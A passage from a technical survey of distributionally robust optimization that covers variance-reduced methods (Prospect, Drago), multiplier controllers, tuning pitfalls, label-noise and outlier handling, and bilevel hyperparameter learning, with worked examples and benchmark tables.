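SAGA, a *variance reduction* method for ERM, stores the most recent gradient of every example. At each step it draws one example, computes its new gradient, subtracts the stored one and adds the average of all the stored gradients. As the model settles, the stored and new gradients become nearly equal and the noise disappears. The step size can then stay constant, and the error shrinks by a fixed factor per pass over the data, which is called a *linear rate*.

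Mehta, Roulet and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Bias and Variance Reduction*, extend this to penalized DRO with an algorithm called Prospect. It stores a loss $l_i$, a weight $\rho_i$ and a gradient $g_i$ for every example, and repeats these steps:

1. Draw two examples, $i$ and $j$.
2. Move the model along $Nq_i\nabla\ell_i(\theta)-N\rho_i g_i+\sum_k\rho_kg_k$, where $q$ is the current set of worst-case weights.
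3. Replace the stored loss of example $j$ with its new value, and recompute the exact worst-case weights $q$ from the stored losses.
4. Replace $g_i$ and $\rho_i$ with their new values.

Prospect computes the worst-case weights from stored values of all $N$ losses, which avoids the bias of small batches. Some stored values are out of date, which causes an error in the weights, but this error shrinks and vanishes once the model stops changing. For example, with losses 0, 1, 2 and 5 and a chi-square penalty of $\lambda=2$, the largest loss should have a relative weight of 2.5, but it gets 2.125 if its stored value is 4.

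Prospect uses a *spectral* uncertainty set. The trainer picks a list of weights in increasing order, and the adversary assigns them to the examples, giving the largest weight to the largest loss. CVaR is an example, with equal weights for the worst fraction $\alpha$ of examples and zero for the rest. The penalty pulls the weights toward uniform.

The guarantee requires convex losses with bounded gradients and curvature, and an added $\ell_2$ penalty with coefficient $\mu$. Prospect then converges linearly for any positive DRO penalty, if the step size is small enough. When the DRO penalty is large enough, the number of steps is of order

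$$\big(N+\kappa\kappa_\sigma\big)\log(1/\epsilon),$$

where $\kappa=1+L/\mu$, $L$ is the curvature bound, and $\kappa_\sigma$ is $N$ times the largest weight in the list ($1/\alpha$ for CVaR). Without a DRO penalty, the worst-case weights can jump when two losses cross, so the objective has kinks. Prospect still converges in that case, and it may keep its linear rate if no two losses are equal at the solution.

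Prospect has one step size to tune, while a primal–dual method has two. Mehta and colleagues report that Prospect can converge two to three times as fast as stochastic gradient and saddle-point methods on tabular, image and text benchmarks. This speedup matters most when the trainer needs an accurate solution, but in the 2020 experiments on typed and handwritten digits, the models generalized best before they had converged.

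### Drago: variance reduction for both players

Prospect's guarantee becomes much weaker when the penalty is small. Mehta, Diakonikolas and Harchaoui (2024), in *DRAGO*, address this with an algorithm that takes a gradual step for the weights instead of recomputing them exactly. It stores the same three tables and divides the data into blocks of $b$ examples. At each step it does the following:

1. Estimate the model's gradient from the tables, corrected with newly computed gradients on one random block.
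2. Move the model, with a penalty for straying from its recent positions. The penalty covers every position since the algorithm last refreshed the whole table.
3. Estimate all the losses from the tables, corrected on another random block, and take a mirror step for the weights.
4. Refresh the table entries of the next block, in a fixed order.

Each correction adds a scaled difference between new and stored values, so the updates for both the model and the adversary extrapolate. The fixed order in step 4 guarantees that no entry is older than $N/b$ steps, while random refreshing does not.

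The number of steps is of order

$$\Big(\frac Nb+\frac{\kappa_QL}{\mu}+\frac Nb\sqrt{\frac{NG^2}{\mu\lambda}}\Big)\log\frac1\epsilon$$

for any positive penalty $\lambda$, where $\kappa_Q$ is $N$ times the largest weight in the uncertainty set. A penalty 100 times smaller multiplies the last term by ten. Prospect's bound for small penalties contains a term in $1/\lambda^3$, which would grow a millionfold. Drago also works with any closed, convex set of example weights for which the penalized worst case is easy to compute, including f-divergence balls.

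Both methods need a lot of memory for large models. Linear models need only one stored number per example, because the gradient of an example's loss is a multiple of its input. But a ResNet-50 has about 25 million parameters, so storing one gradient for each of the 4,795 Waterbirds images would take nearly 500 gigabytes. The convexity assumption also excludes such networks.

### A guarantee for one neuron with corrupted labels

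For non-convex models, most results guarantee only a point with a small gradient. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger result for a single neuron that computes $\sigma(w\cdot x)$, where $\sigma$ is a known function such as ReLU. The data come from several known groups, and an adversary may have corrupted the labels in any way.

Let $w_*$ be the best neuron for the worst-group objective, and let OPT be its squared error on its own worst group. The algorithm returns a neuron $\hat w$ with

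$$\|\hat w-w_*\|^2\;\le\;C\cdot\mathrm{OPT}+\epsilon,$$

where $C$ is a constant that does not depend on the number of groups or parameters. A similar bound holds for the squared error under the group weights that are worst for $w_*$. If some neuron fits every group perfectly, OPT is zero and the algorithm recovers it to within $\epsilon$. If the labels are badly corrupted, the bound may be loose. Even with one group, no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve $C=1$ in this setting, so a constant factor is the most one can hope for.

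In every group, extreme input values must be exponentially rare, and the inputs must vary in all directions within the region where the neuron is clearly active. Under these conditions, the method needs about $md/\epsilon^2$ examples for $m$ groups and $d$ parameters, which matches the best rate for convex group DRO up to logarithmic factors. It also works without a penalty on the group weights.

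Cao and colleagues extrapolate the group weights instead of the model. An earlier method for one neuron extrapolated the model, which requires a second copy of all its parameters and is hard to combine with standard optimizers such as Adam. An extra set of group weights takes almost no memory. However, extrapolated weights can be negative, which makes the proof harder because the usual convexity arguments fail. For example, if a group's weight falls from 0.3 to 0.1, its extrapolated weight is $-0.1$.

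### The adversary's step size is a time scale

Suppose the algorithm computes every group's loss at each step, and one group's loss exceeds another's by 1. With exponentiated gradient, the ratio of the higher-loss group's weight to the other's grows by a factor of $e^{s_q}$ per step. At $s_q=0.01$, the ratio is 2.7 after 100 steps and about 22,000 after 1,000. More generally, the adversary takes about $1/(s_q\times\text{gap})$ steps to respond to a gap between two losses.

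The same $s_q$ can therefore have very different effects in runs of different lengths. With $s_q=0.01$, the ratio reaches only 1.45 after one pass over Waterbirds, which is 37 updates. After 30 passes it would be about 66,000, and the model would be training almost entirely on one group. If the algorithm samples only one group at random per step, as in 2019, the ratio takes $m$ times as long to reach these values.

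Exponentiated gradient also responds slowly when the worst group changes, because the ratio of two groups' weights depends on the sum of all past gaps between their losses. If group A was worse by 1 for 1,000 steps and group B then becomes worse by 1, B's weight needs another 1,000 steps to catch up, and until then the model trains mainly on the wrong group. The same lag makes the players circle in the game $xy$.

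### Smoothing, caps and a delayed start

In *STaR-DRO*, Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) test several ways to damp the weights. Their task is to label sentences from messages between patients and clinicians with a communication type, a subtype and the supporting text. The nine types serve as groups, and they range from 930 annotations to 26. Fine-tuning uses batches of three examples, so most batches contain nothing from most groups.

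The method changes group DRO in five ways:

- It replaces each group's batch loss with a running average, which a single batch moves by between 3% and 30%.
- It divides these averages by the mean for the groups present, so the weights respond to relative difficulty and not to the overall level of the loss.
- It uses a Tsallis mirror step that can set a group's weight to exactly zero.
- It converts the weights into multipliers between 1 and a cap $U$, and only groups above the uniform weight get a multiplier above 1.
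- It starts reweighting in the second of three epochs, when a high loss is more likely to mean that a group is hard and not that the model is untrained.

With nine groups and $U=15$, a group that holds 24.5% of the adversary's weight gets a multiplier of about 4.4. Because the loss is a weighted average, a high multiplier on one example reduces the share of the others in its batch. In a batch of three examples with multipliers 4.4, 1 and 1, each of the two easier examples has 16% of the total weight, instead of the 33% it would have with equal multipliers. Easy groups can therefore be suppressed even though their multiplier never falls below 1, contrary to what Fodeh and colleagues argue.

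The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for the communication type. The models are Llama language models of four sizes, and the baseline is fine-tuning without reweighting.

| Parameters | Ordinary fine-tuning | Group DRO | STaR-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 77.86 | 75.91 | 77.78 |
| 3 billion | 78.85 | 76.74 | 79.98 |
| 8 billion | 78.61 | 76.94 | 79.77 |
| 70 billion | 79.24 | 80.02 | 81.47 |

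Fodeh and colleagues say that the method improves this score at all four sizes, but the score is slightly lower for the smallest model. Scores for the subtype rose at every size, by 0.3 to 1.5 points. Ordinary group DRO also started in the second epoch, but it did worse than plain fine-tuning on the three smaller models. The delayed start alone therefore does not explain the difference, and no comparison isolates its effect.

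Removing one device at a time from the 3-billion-parameter model shows what the others contribute:

| Method | Change in F1 from ordinary fine-tuning | Average group loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0 | 0.328 |
| Group DRO | −2.11 | 0.301 |
| STaR-DRO | +1.13 | 0.293 |
| Without capped multipliers | −0.55 | 0.310 |
| Without running averages | +0.07 | 0.310 |
| Without relative losses | +0.27 | 0.319 |

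The capped multipliers matter most for F1. STaR-DRO and ordinary group DRO have almost the same validation loss on the rare groups (0.2855 and 0.2862), but STaR-DRO has a lower loss on the frequent groups (0.309 compared with 0.332). The frequent groups also had the higher loss under ordinary fine-tuning (0.358, compared with 0.313 for the rare groups), so the damping devices improved on group DRO mainly where the loss had been highest.

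The adversary's step size still needs tuning. In the recommended setting, two groups ended with about a quarter of the weight each and the other seven shared the rest. More aggressive settings put over 94% of the weight on two groups. With weak settings, every group ended with between 9% and 11%, which is nearly equivalent to ERM. Fodeh and colleagues suggest reducing the effective step size in proportion to the number of groups, and tracking the entropy of the weights during training to see whether they are becoming more concentrated or more uniform.

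### Controllers for multipliers

Ordinary gradient ascent on a Lagrange multiplier adds up past constraint violations, just as exponentiated gradient adds up past losses. After a long violation the multiplier is too large, and it stays too large for a while after the model satisfies the constraint. Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, borrow a remedy from control engineering, where an *integral* controller reacts to the accumulated error and a *proportional* one to the current error. Using both gives the update

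$$u_{t+1}=u_t+k_i\,e_t+k_p\,(\bar e_t-\bar e_{t-1}),$$

where $u$ is the multiplier, $e_t$ is the current violation and $\bar e_t$ is a running average of the violations. (The algorithm also keeps multipliers for inequality constraints from going below zero.) With $k_p=0$ this is gradient ascent. With $k_p=k_i$ and no smoothing, it is the optimistic gradient step described earlier.

The second term responds to changes in the violation. Suppose the violation falls from 1.0 to 0.5, with $k_i=0.1$, $k_p=1$ and no smoothing. Gradient ascent still raises the multiplier by 0.05 because the constraint is not yet satisfied, whereas the controller lowers it by 0.45 before the model overshoots. In the game $xy$, when the players take turns and $y$ uses this update, the distance from the saddle point falls below 1% of its starting value in 100 steps. Gradient ascent leaves the distance at about 1.

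The same formula explains why momentum, which helps in ordinary training, does harm here. Momentum with coefficient $\beta$ and step size $a$ is equivalent to a controller with $k_p=-a\beta/(1-\beta)^2$, which is $-9$ at $a=0.1$ and $\beta=0.9$. Because $k_p$ is negative, the multiplier rises faster when the violation is shrinking and slower when it is growing.

Sohrabi and colleagues tested the controller on three problems. In the first, they trained a linear classifier to distinguish two kinds of iris flower, with one constraint per training example. The controller was the only method that found the correct multipliers, although every method that did not diverge classified all the flowers correctly. Larger values of $k_p$ widened the range of $k_i$ that worked.

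The second was to train an image network on CIFAR-10 while keeping at most 30% of the parameters in each layer. Gradient ascent overshot by 5 to 28 percentage points, depending on the layer, and test accuracy was 84.1%. The controller kept every layer within 2 points of the limit and reached 86.2%. A simpler remedy, resetting a multiplier to zero as soon as the model satisfies its constraint, gave 85.3%. It is unreliable when the estimate of the violation is noisy, because one lucky batch can trigger the reset.

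The third problem required a classifier to give positive predictions at the same rate in ten demographic groups. Both gradient ascent and the controller reduced the largest violation from about 20% to 1.7%. With heavy smoothing, the controller reached 92.4% training accuracy, compared with 89% for gradient ascent. Without smoothing, its multipliers became unstable because the difference between two noisy measurements is mostly noise.

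None of these tests used a DRO objective, but the update would apply directly to the radius multiplier. The violation would be the adversary's divergence minus $\rho$, and the Wasserstein and generative methods described earlier already update their multipliers with plain gradient steps on this quantity. Small batches give noisy estimates of the divergence, so smoothing would probably matter here too. Sohrabi and colleagues recommend tuning by starting with a large $k_p$, then trying values of $k_i$ near a step size that already works for gradient ascent.

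## 2021 to 2026: choosing the set, the penalty and the stopping point

Convergence theorems assume that the uncertainty set and its radius are given. In practice the trainer has to choose both, along with the batch size, two step sizes, the regularization and which checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) to keep. Bad choices usually produce a model that is no better than ERM, or one that fits a few odd examples but fits the rest worse. The robust training loss can fall steadily in both cases, and training rarely diverges.

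### Symptoms of a bad setting

| Setting | Too little | Too much | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty set | The model fails on shifts outside the set, such as new kinds of input when the adversary can only reweight old ones | The worst-case data look like nothing the model will meet, and predictions drift toward equal probabilities | Some experiments, mostly on small datasets |
| Radius (a large radius means a low multiplier) | Weights stay near uniform and the model matches ERM | A few examples or groups hold nearly all the weight, and average accuracy falls | Many sweeps |
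| Batch size | The robust loss of the batches is far below that of the whole dataset | Training slows down, unless the model's step size rises with the batch | Experiments with linear classifiers |
| Adversary's step size relative to the model's | Weights hardly leave their starting values | Weights pile up on one or two groups, or training converges smoothly to a poor model | Experiments, but no value that transfers between tasks |
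| Regularization | Every group reaches zero training loss, and the worst group does no better than under ERM | Training accuracy is poor even in the large groups | Repeated experiments with neural networks |
| Training time before the saved checkpoint | Hard groups still have a high training loss | Training accuracy in the smallest group rises while its validation accuracy falls | Experiments on early stopping; picking the best checkpoint by validation accuracy is mostly habit |

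The advice on regularization has the best support, because Sagawa and colleagues and later Idrissi and colleagues both trained the same kinds of network with and without it. Other common practices are habits. Researchers often pick a divergence for its convenient dual form rather than its resemblance to the shift they expect, and they reuse optimizer settings. Shen and colleagues tuned theirs on one dataset and kept them for two others. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* fixed the adversary's step size at 0.1 and swept only the transport penalty $\gamma$.

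### How noisy the worst group's accuracy is

Researchers usually choose the trained model with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. This accuracy is measured on very few examples. An accuracy $a$ measured on $n$ examples has a standard error of $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$. With 50 examples and a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error is 4.2 percentage points, and reducing it to one point takes 900 examples. In CelebA, the smallest validation group has 182 photographs, which gives a standard error of about 2.6 points at an accuracy of 85%.

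Taking the minimum over groups biases the estimate of worst-group accuracy downward. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 90% in each of four groups, and each group has 50 validation examples. The lowest of the four measured accuracies will then average about 85.5%.

Choosing the best of many models biases the measured accuracy in the opposite direction, upward. Suppose 16 settings all have a true accuracy of 90% in the smallest group. If their errors were independent, the best measured accuracy would average 96.7%. The errors are correlated because every setting is evaluated on the same 50 examples, so the actual bias is smaller, but it is still present. An unbiased estimate needs a test set that was not used for the selection.

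Each saved checkpoint is another candidate, so a run whose worst-group accuracy fluctuates gives more chances to pick a lucky peak. Averaging the score over neighboring checkpoints or several random seeds would reduce this risk, but it would not help if the validation data differ from the deployment data. Shen and colleagues report that results varied by 8 to 10% between seeds on a dataset of colored digits in which only the test digits were rotated. They rotated the validation digits too, to make tuning meaningful.

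### Tuned DRO against tuned ERM

A comparison is fair only if ERM gets as much tuning as the robust method. Idrissi and colleagues found that such tuning removed most of group DRO's lead on images.

Tabular data is another test, because real tables often come from several places or years. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) compares ordinary models, distributionally robust learners and methods designed to generalize to new domains. It concludes that better accuracy on the training distribution is likely to drive gains under shift. It also suggests combining losses such as group DRO with better network architectures.

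*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) cites earlier work that found robust methods ineffective on real shifts in tabular data. It studies shifts in which the relationship between the inputs and the label changes. DRO may guard against a different change from the one that occurs. Suppose 80% of people with a certain job earn more than a cutoff in the training data. A divergence-based adversary puts extra weight on the other 20%, which pushes the model's prediction toward one half. If the true share in another state is 90%, the model has moved in the wrong direction.

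The choice of model can matter as much as the objective. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) gives baseline results for data from Arizona, Massachusetts and Michigan. The figures below are worst-case accuracies, averaged over three tasks with training and testing in the same state and three with training in one state and testing in another.

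| Model, without a robust objective | Same state | Different state |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network trained by ERM | 63.7 | 62.6 |
| CatBoost (boosted decision trees) | 65.4 | 64.1 |
| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | 66.0 | 64.3 |
| TabICL (a pretrained model for tables) | 66.8 | 64.5 |

Boosted trees trained without a robust objective score about two points higher than the neural network. A robust neural network that beats its ERM counterpart by the same margin would therefore only match them.

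Some experiments show much larger gains for DRO, but against a weak baseline. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* reports results on the Adult census data with six groups, defined by race and by whether income is above the cutoff. The training data had equal numbers of examples at every education level, and the test data did not. Worst-group accuracy was 8.2% for ERM, 56.1% for group DRO, and 61.3% for group DRO with a Wasserstein ball around each group.

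Only about 24% of the people in the dataset have high incomes, so a model that mostly predicts low incomes does well on average but fails on three of the six groups. ERM with equal group weights would probably close much of the gap, but it was not among the baselines. The difference between group DRO and the new method is also only slightly larger than group DRO's reported spread (3.9 points) and smaller than the new method's (6.1 points).

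### When the hardest examples are wrong labels

A worst-case objective gives more weight to examples with high losses, and mislabeled examples usually have high losses. Suppose a fraction $\epsilon$ of the labels is wrong and all the mislabeled examples fall in the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the data. They then make up $\epsilon/\alpha$ of the weight in CVaR. With 2% wrong labels and $\alpha=0.1$, mislabeled examples get a fifth of the weight, compared with 2% under ERM.

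In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) showed the effect on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. They trained a small network on 5,049 records with ERM, CVaR and chi-square DRO, and tracked accuracy on four overlapping groups (White, other races, male and female). Both robust methods were less accurate than ERM, and their accuracy jumped up and down. Their losses still fell steadily, so the optimizer was working and the problem was the objective.

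They then trained an ERM model, deleted the 200 training records with the highest losses, and repeated this four more times. On the remaining 4,049 records, the robust methods were accurate and stable. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels, ERM barely changed, but the robust methods became worse and unstable again.

The deletion test is less conclusive than the label-flipping test. Deleting the records with the highest losses removes genuine hard cases along with the errors. It also makes the remaining losses more alike, which brings any DRO objective closer to ERM. The label-flipping test isolates the effect of label errors because the flipped labels are known to be wrong.

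DORO's remedy is to ignore the very worst examples and apply DRO to the rest. Its objective is the lowest robust loss one can get by discarding a fraction $\epsilon$ of the data:

1. Draw a batch of $n$ examples and sort their losses.
2. Discard the $\lfloor\epsilon n\rfloor$ highest losses, where the brackets mean rounding down.
3. Find the best threshold $\eta$ for the remaining examples and take a gradient step on their CVaR or chi-square loss.

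For example, suppose ten examples have losses of 8, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and the 8 comes from a wrong label. CVaR at $\alpha=0.2$ is 5.5, and the mislabelled example gets half the weight. With $\epsilon=0.1$, DORO drops that example, and the CVaR of the other nine is about 2.6. Rounding matters in small batches. With $\epsilon=0.01$ and a batch of 64, step 2 discards nothing because $0.01 \times 64 = 0.64$ rounds down to zero.

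The trainer has to set $\epsilon$ at least as high as the true share of bad examples, which is usually unknown. Setting it too high defeats the purpose of DRO, because training could drop a minority group that makes up less than $\epsilon$ of the data and has the highest losses. Zhai and colleagues report that their method performs better and is more stable than plain DRO on COMPAS, CelebA and CivilComments, without using group labels in training.

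### Using knowledge of what clean data look like

An algorithm that uses only losses can't distinguish mislabeled examples from examples of a neglected group. In *Outlier-Robust Distributionally Robust Optimization via Unbalanced Optimal Transport*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) therefore use outside knowledge to define a function $h(z)$ that is large for implausible data. If the trainer has a rough estimate of the mean of the clean data, $h(z)$ can be a multiple of the distance from $z$ to that estimate.

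They also change the distance that defines the uncertainty set. Under the ordinary Wasserstein distance, the clean distribution may be far from the training data, because a few extreme outliers must be moved a long way to match it. Their *unbalanced* distance lets the adversary reweight the examples before moving them, with a penalty of $\beta$ per unit of KL divergence. Dropping a tenth of the data gives a KL divergence of only $\log(1/0.9)\approx0.105$, however far away those points are.

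The larger set would not help by itself, because outliers have high losses and the adversary would rather keep them. Subtracting $h$ from the loss removes that incentive. With the transport price $\gamma$ fixed, the problem becomes

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{z_0}\left[\exp\left(\frac{\sup_z\{\ell(\theta;z)-h(z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)\}}{\gamma\beta}\right)\right].$$

When $\gamma$ is large, the points stay where they are, and each gets an extra weight of $e^{-h(z_0)/(\gamma\beta)}$. In the regression experiments, $h$ is five times the distance from the estimated mean and $\gamma\beta=60$. A point 25 units away therefore gets an extra weight of 0.12, compared with 1 for a point at the mean.

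The classification test used 100 synthetic points with ten features each, and a tenth of the points were corrupted. The table shows accuracy as the outliers move farther away. The middle column shows results for an earlier method, which uses CVaR to filter outliers.

| Contamination factor | Wasserstein DRO | CVaR filter | Unbalanced transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 73% | 72% | 92% |
| 10 | 66% | 79% | 93% |
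| 30 | 68% | 90% | 96% |
| 100 | 56% | 97% | 95% |

The CVaR filter works well only when the outliers are far from the rest of the data and therefore easy to recognize. The new method is also much faster on large samples. On a regression with 20,000 points it took 22 seconds, while the CVaR filter, which relies on a commercial solver, had not finished after 12,000 seconds.

These tasks are all synthetic and linear, the outliers are far from the clean mean by construction, and the comparison does not include ERM. Mislabeled photographs that look normal would not stand out by their distance from a mean. Wang and colleagues state that without reliable prior knowledge, good performance is impossible and their method can do worse than ordinary DRO. Their advice, which follows from the formula more than from sweeps, is to raise the weight on $h$ when that knowledge is trustworthy and to avoid a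 very small $\beta$, which admits too many unlikely distributions.

### A guarantee under contamination

Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, object to building outliers into the uncertainty set. Outliers corrupt the training data before the learner chooses a model, whereas a distribution shift happens afterwards. They treat the two separately, so the problem reduces to ordinary DRO when the data are clean and to ordinary outlier-robust learning when the uncertainty set has radius zero.

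In their setting, an attacker sees the clean sample and replaces any fraction $\epsilon$ of it. The model's loss is a convex function of a linear score $w\cdot x$, with slope at most $\zeta$. For a Wasserstein ball that limits the average distance moved, the robust loss then equals the average loss plus a penalty on the size of $w$, so no inner maximization remains, but the outliers still corrupt the average.

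The algorithm alternates between updating one auxiliary number per example and updating $w$. The update for $w$ needs a weighted average of the inputs, and the algorithm replaces the plain average with a robust estimate that stays close to the clean value. The error in the robust loss is then at most of order

$$\|w^*\|\,\sigma\,\zeta\,\sqrt{\epsilon},$$

where $w^*$ is the best model and $\sigma$ bounds the spread of the clean inputs in any direction. About $d/\epsilon$ examples are enough for $d$ features, up to logarithms.

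The square root arises because a few outliers can shift the mean without making the variance implausibly large. If 1% of the points lie ten standard deviations from the mean on one side, they shift the mean by 0.1 standard deviations but only about double the variance. Without stronger assumptions, an algorithm can't rule out that such points are genuine. The bound does not grow with the number of features, but it applies only to linear models, so it can't be used to choose $\epsilon$ in DORO when the model is a neural network.

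### A larger grid of formulations

The standard way to choose the remaining settings is a grid search, which fits one model for each combination and keeps the one with the best validation score. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DRO*, made this easier with dro, an open-source Python library. It has 14 DRO formulations and nine types of model, from linear classifiers to boosted trees and neural networks, and supports 79 of the possible pairings of formulation and model. It solves linear and kernel models almost exactly, and trees and neural networks approximately. In 2025 it did not yet include group DRO.

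The library follows the interface of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning package, so scikit-learn's tuning tools work with it directly. Fitting a KL model to 10,000 examples took 2.25 seconds, against 32 seconds with a basic implementation. Five-fold cross-validation over ten radii needs 50 fits, which would take less than two minutes instead of about 27.

A fast grid search can still choose the wrong radius. Ordinary cross-validation measures average performance on held-out data from the training distribution, which contain no shift, so it tends to favor a radius close to zero. The validation data must contain the shift, or at least group labels. The library can also generate the worst-case distribution for a fitted linear model. The trainer can then check whether its data are plausible, which a validation score does not measure.

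Sweeping only the multiplier can also mislead. In the Adult experiment, the best $\gamma$ was $10^{-4}$, the lowest in the sweep, which usually means that the grid should extend further. But results hardly changed over several orders of magnitude of $\gamma$, possibly because of the inner search. It takes 100 gradient steps of size 0.05, so an input can move by at most five times the largest gradient along its path. When $\gamma$ is very small, the number of steps may set the effective radius instead of $\gamma$.

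### Learning the penalty and the radii from held-out data

Shen and colleagues replace the grid with gradient steps on the settings themselves. They start from group DRO with a penalty on the group weights. Split the network into a linear last layer $W$ and everything below it, the encoder $\theta$. For $m$ groups, the training problem for the last layer is

$$\min_W\max_q\;T(W,q)=\sum_{g=1}^m q_gL_g^{\text{train}}(W;\theta)-\frac\lambda2\Big\|q-\frac1m\mathbf 1\Big\|^2+\frac\mu2\|W\|^2 .$$

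The multiplier $\lambda$ limits how far the weights can move from equal shares, and $\mu$ sets the strength of the $\ell_2$ penalty. If two groups have losses of 0.6 and 0.2, the weight on the worse group is 0.52 at $\lambda=10$, 0.7 at $\lambda=1$ and 1 at $\lambda=0.4$ or below.

An outer problem chooses the settings by the worst group's loss on validation data:

$$\min_{\theta,\;\lambda\ge0}\;\max_p\;\sum_{g=1}^m p_gL_g^{\text{val}}(W;\theta)+\frac\mu2\|\theta\|^2,$$

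where $W$ must solve the training problem. This is a *bilevel* problem, one optimization inside another, and here both levels are min–max problems with their own group weights, $q$ for training and $p$ for validation. Only the last layer belongs to the inner level because the method needs an inner problem that is convex in the model and concave in the weights.

The same structure can hold more settings. A *hierarchical* uncertainty set lets the adversary mix the groups and also change the data within each one:

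$$\mathcal U=\Big\{\sum_{g}q_gQ_g:\;W_\infty(Q_g,P_g)\le\rho_g\Big\}.$$

A bound on the distance $W_\infty$ limits how far any example can move, whereas the Wasserstein balls of earlier sections limit the average transport cost. The adversary moves the encoder's output for an example, not the image or text itself. The 2025 method that introduced these sets approximates the worst move with one gradient step. It sets each group's radius by a rule of thumb, dividing a common constant by the square root of the group's size.

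With two classes, a logistic loss and a last layer with weight vector $w$, the worst move of the encoder's output within radius $\rho_g$ lowers the score of the correct answer by exactly $\rho_g\|w\|$. With a score of 2, $\|w\|=1.5$ and $\rho_g=0.38$, the loss rises from 0.13 to 0.21. This formula removes the inner search, and the radii $\rho_g$ join $\lambda$ as variables of the outer problem. For more than two classes, the formula gives an upper bound.

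### From two nested problems to one

Solving the training problem completely before each change of the settings would take too much computation. The reduction to one problem uses the duality gap of the training problem:

$$\text{gap}(W,q)=\max_{q'}T(W,q')-\min_{W'}T(W',q)\;\ge\;0 .$$

The gap is zero exactly when $(W,q)$ is a saddle point. "$W$ solves the training problem" is therefore the same as "the gap is at most zero", and a penalty with a coefficient $\kappa$ can replace that constraint:

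$$\min_{\theta,\lambda,\rho_g,W,q}\;\max_{p,W',q'}\;\Big\{\text{validation loss}+\kappa\,\big[T(W,q')-T(W',q)\big]\Big\}.$$

The last layer also has the $\ell_2$ term from above. Suppose the best reply for the weights would raise $T$ to 0.9 and the best reply for the last layer would lower it to 0.6. With $\kappa=10$, this gap of 0.3 adds 3 to the objective. The objective is now minimized over the training weights $q$, because they are chosen to close the gap.

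The combined problem is a single game, so a primal–dual method can solve it. Each round first adds quadratic terms that keep the variables near their current values, making the game convex in the minimizing variables and concave in the maximizing ones. It then takes stochastic primal–dual steps. In their experiments, Shen and colleagues took one step per round and chose the model by validation accuracy instead of waiting for convergence.

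### What the generalization theorem promises

The accompanying theorem bounds the tuned model's true worst-group loss. The excess over any fixed reference model consists of the sampling error in the smallest groups, the smallest value over all settings of

$$\mu+\lambda+\frac{1}{\mu\lambda\,n_{\text{train}}},$$

and a price for tuning of order $\sqrt{k\log(\cdot)/n_{\text{val}}}$. Here $n_{\text{train}}$ and $n_{\text{val}}$ are the sizes of the smallest training and validation groups, and $k$ is the number of tuned settings. Strong penalties bias the model away from the pure worst-group objective, and weak ones make it sensitive to which examples happened to be in the training set. With constants set to one, the best compromise is $\mu=\lambda=n_{\text{train}}^{-1/3}$, so this error shrinks only with the cube root of the smallest group's size.

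Tuning over a continuous range avoids missing the best value between two grid points, and its statistical error bound is no worse than a grid's. The bound can still be large. With four groups, per-group radii give $k=6$, and if the smallest validation group has 172 examples, $\sqrt{k/n_{\text{val}}}$ is about 0.19 before the logarithmic factor. The basic theorem also assumes a fixed encoder, and the bound would be vacuous if the 25 million parameters of a ResNet-50 encoder counted toward $k$.

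### Does learned tuning beat a grid?

The experiments combine changes in the group proportions with changes inside the smallest group. In a colored-digit dataset, the smallest group's digits are rotated by 90 degrees in the validation and test data. In CelebA, blond men wear glasses only in the test data. In CivilComments, toxic comments that mention Black identity always mention white identity too in the test data, but never in the training data. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

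| Method | Colored digits | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 71.3 | 59.2 | 34.8 |
| Hierarchical sets, settings from a grid | 72.7 | 72.4 | 40.8 |
| Bilevel, $\lambda$ learned, no radii | 73.9 | 77.0 | 57.9 |
| Bilevel, grid search for $\lambda$ and one radius | 73.7 | 82.1 | 57.9 |
| Bilevel, $\lambda$ and one radius per group learned | 74.2 | 82.8 | 57.4 |

Learning the radii gave about the same accuracy as a grid search inside the same framework. The results differed by at most 0.7 points, while the spread between runs reached 6.5 points. The CelebA test group has only 116 photographs, so the 0.7-point gap there is less than one photograph per run. Adding within-group radii raised accuracy on CelebA by almost 6 points.

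The larger jump, from ordinary training to the bilevel framework, may also come from training the encoder on validation data, which the bilevel method does because the encoder belongs to the outer problem. The group DRO baseline uses validation data only for choosing settings. On the colored digits, those data include the rotated digits. On CivilComments, Shen and colleagues moved comments only between the training and test sets, so the validation set probably still contains some comments of the kind the test targets. Deep feature reweighting can also use validation data, but Shen and colleagues compared only with the version that retrains on training data. Average accuracy on CivilComments fell from 88.0% with hierarchical sets to 78.5% with the bilevel method.

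Another version needs group labels for only 3% to 15% of the validation data. A second network predicts the groups of the other examples, and the outer problem trains it to reduce the worst-group validation loss, with a penalty that keeps the predicted group proportions realistic. This version reached 76.7% on CelebA, against 66.7% for the best earlier method in the comparison, and 68.2% on CivilComments, against 57.4% for the version with full group labels. Having fewer labels should not improve results this much, so the two versions' results may differ in more than the labels. When this version also learned within-group radii, they all shrank to zero.

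Shen and colleagues say that their bilevel method runs faster, but a single run was faster than one with hierarchical sets only on CelebA, where it took 129 seconds compared with 3,145. It took 6,674 seconds on the digits, compared with 405, and 3,912 on CivilComments, compared with 625. The older method's grid has 16 settings, so a fair comparison multiplies its time by 16. The bilevel method then takes about as long on the digits, less than half as long on CivilComments and less than 1% of the time on CelebA.

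### Changing the radius during training

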